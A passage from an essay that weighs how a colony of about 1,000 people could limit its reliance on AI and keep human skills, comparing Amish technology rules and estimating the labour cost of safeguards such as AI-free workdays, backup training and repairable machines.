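That objection holds for colonies where AI keeps running essential production. It is weaker against a colony that used AI only during construction, because it doesn't matter much who designed an air plant if people can operate and repair it.

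The reader is probably right that 1,000 people can agree on rules, including limits on AI, more easily than 100 million can. But the reader also expects founders to make their colony as small as possible, and a smaller colony has more unfilled jobs, which makes limits on AI harder to keep. Shared values could protect the colony from advertising and politics, but they wouldn't provide the workers to run a chemical plant.

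The Amish are the best-known community that chooses its technology. About 400,000 live in North America, in church districts of a few dozen families. Each district sets its own rules, considering how a device would affect family and community life. Many districts allow a telephone in a shared shed but not in the house. Farmers may power a stationary machine with an engine but use horses to pull equipment through the fields. Workshops without mains electricity often run their tools on compressed air from a diesel-powered compressor.

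They have kept such limits for more than a century, and most of their children choose to join the church. Sharing a telephone limits its use because people make fewer calls when they have to walk to the phone. People may likewise use AI less when it is harder to reach. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people used AI more often when access cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. A colony could put its AI in one building and require people to write down what they had already tried before asking it for help.

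But the Amish do not maintain an industrial base. They buy steel, engines, diesel, cloth and batteries, hire drivers with cars, and go to modern hospitals. Many earn the money by selling furniture, food and building work to their neighbours. They are only partially isolated, and they have preserved farm and workshop skills while other people run the refineries and drug factories. Members who dislike the rules can also leave for the surrounding society. In an isolated colony, they would have to stay, and would have good reason to campaign for looser rules.

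### What safeguards would cost a group of 1,000

No published study gives the working time needed to protect the residents' skills, so this rough estimate uses simple assumptions. If half of the 1,000 residents work, the colony has 500 workers, each working 1,800 hours a year.

Regular work without AI is the most obvious safeguard. After the Polish study, experts recommended it along with training and performance checks, according to the news site The Decoder. If everyone works without AI one day in ten and gets half as much done on those days, the colony loses 5% of its labour, the equivalent of 25 workers. Single days may not be enough. The Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, and their unaided results still fell. A month without AI each year would lose slightly less labour and might work better, since the Norwegian doctors performed normally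 after they gave up AI completely.

The colony should test people during these periods, because their usual output won't show who can work without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Users who showed signs of AI-style practice tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters for contests that prohibit AI. The study attributes this exception to selection, because the people who qualify for these contests tend to be those who use AI to support their practice. A similar test would show the colony which workers could take over, but it would not improve the others' skills.

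Keeping several trained people for each essential task would take more labour. Suppose the colony wants five people for each of 100 tasks, or 500 places. If each person practises for 72 hours a year, practice takes up the working time of 20 people. If learning a task takes a year and the person then covers it for 20 years, 25 people are in training at any time and need about five instructors. The total is 50 workers, or half a worker per task. Difficult trades would need far more. If every task took ten years to learn and people then covered it for 30, about 167 people would be in training at once.

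Machines that people can repair need gauges they can read, valves they can turn by hand, and parts that a local workshop can make. Such machines usually take more labour to run. If 50 workers look after the colony's equipment and simpler designs take 50% more labour, the colony would need 25 more workers.

Exchanging apprentices with nearby settlements takes little labor. If ten apprentices a year each lost two months to travel and settling in, the settlement would lose less than two years of one person's work annually. Apprentices sent to another planet might be away for years. Exchanges also work only if the settlements don't all lose the same skills, and settlements that use the same AI for the same jobs probably would lose the same ones.

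Together, the working days without AI, the repairable machines and the exchanges take about 52 workers. The cost of backup training depends on how many tasks the colony considers essential:

| Essential tasks | Workers needed for all four safeguards | Share of the 500 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62 | 12% |
| 100 | 102 | 20% |
| 500 | 302 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 552 | 110% |

Without much automation, caring for the residents takes about 400 of the 500 workers, which leaves 100. Safeguards for 100 tasks would occupy all of them, leaving nobody for the fixed work. If machines halved the work of supporting residents, 300 workers would be free, and the same safeguards would take about a third of their time. Safeguards for 500 tasks would take all of it. A small colony can therefore stay independent of AI only while machines save it a great deal of labour, and it has to use much of the saved labour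 for practice.

The amount of backup training, like other fixed work, does not grow with the population. Safeguarding 1,000 tasks would take about 20% of the workers in a group of 10,000, the same share as safeguarding 100 tasks in a group of 1,000.

If the machines stopped, the colony would again have only about 100 people for fixed work, enough to staff about 20 posts around the clock. If it needed to staff more posts than that, it would rely heavily on AI no matter how well its people had kept their skills.
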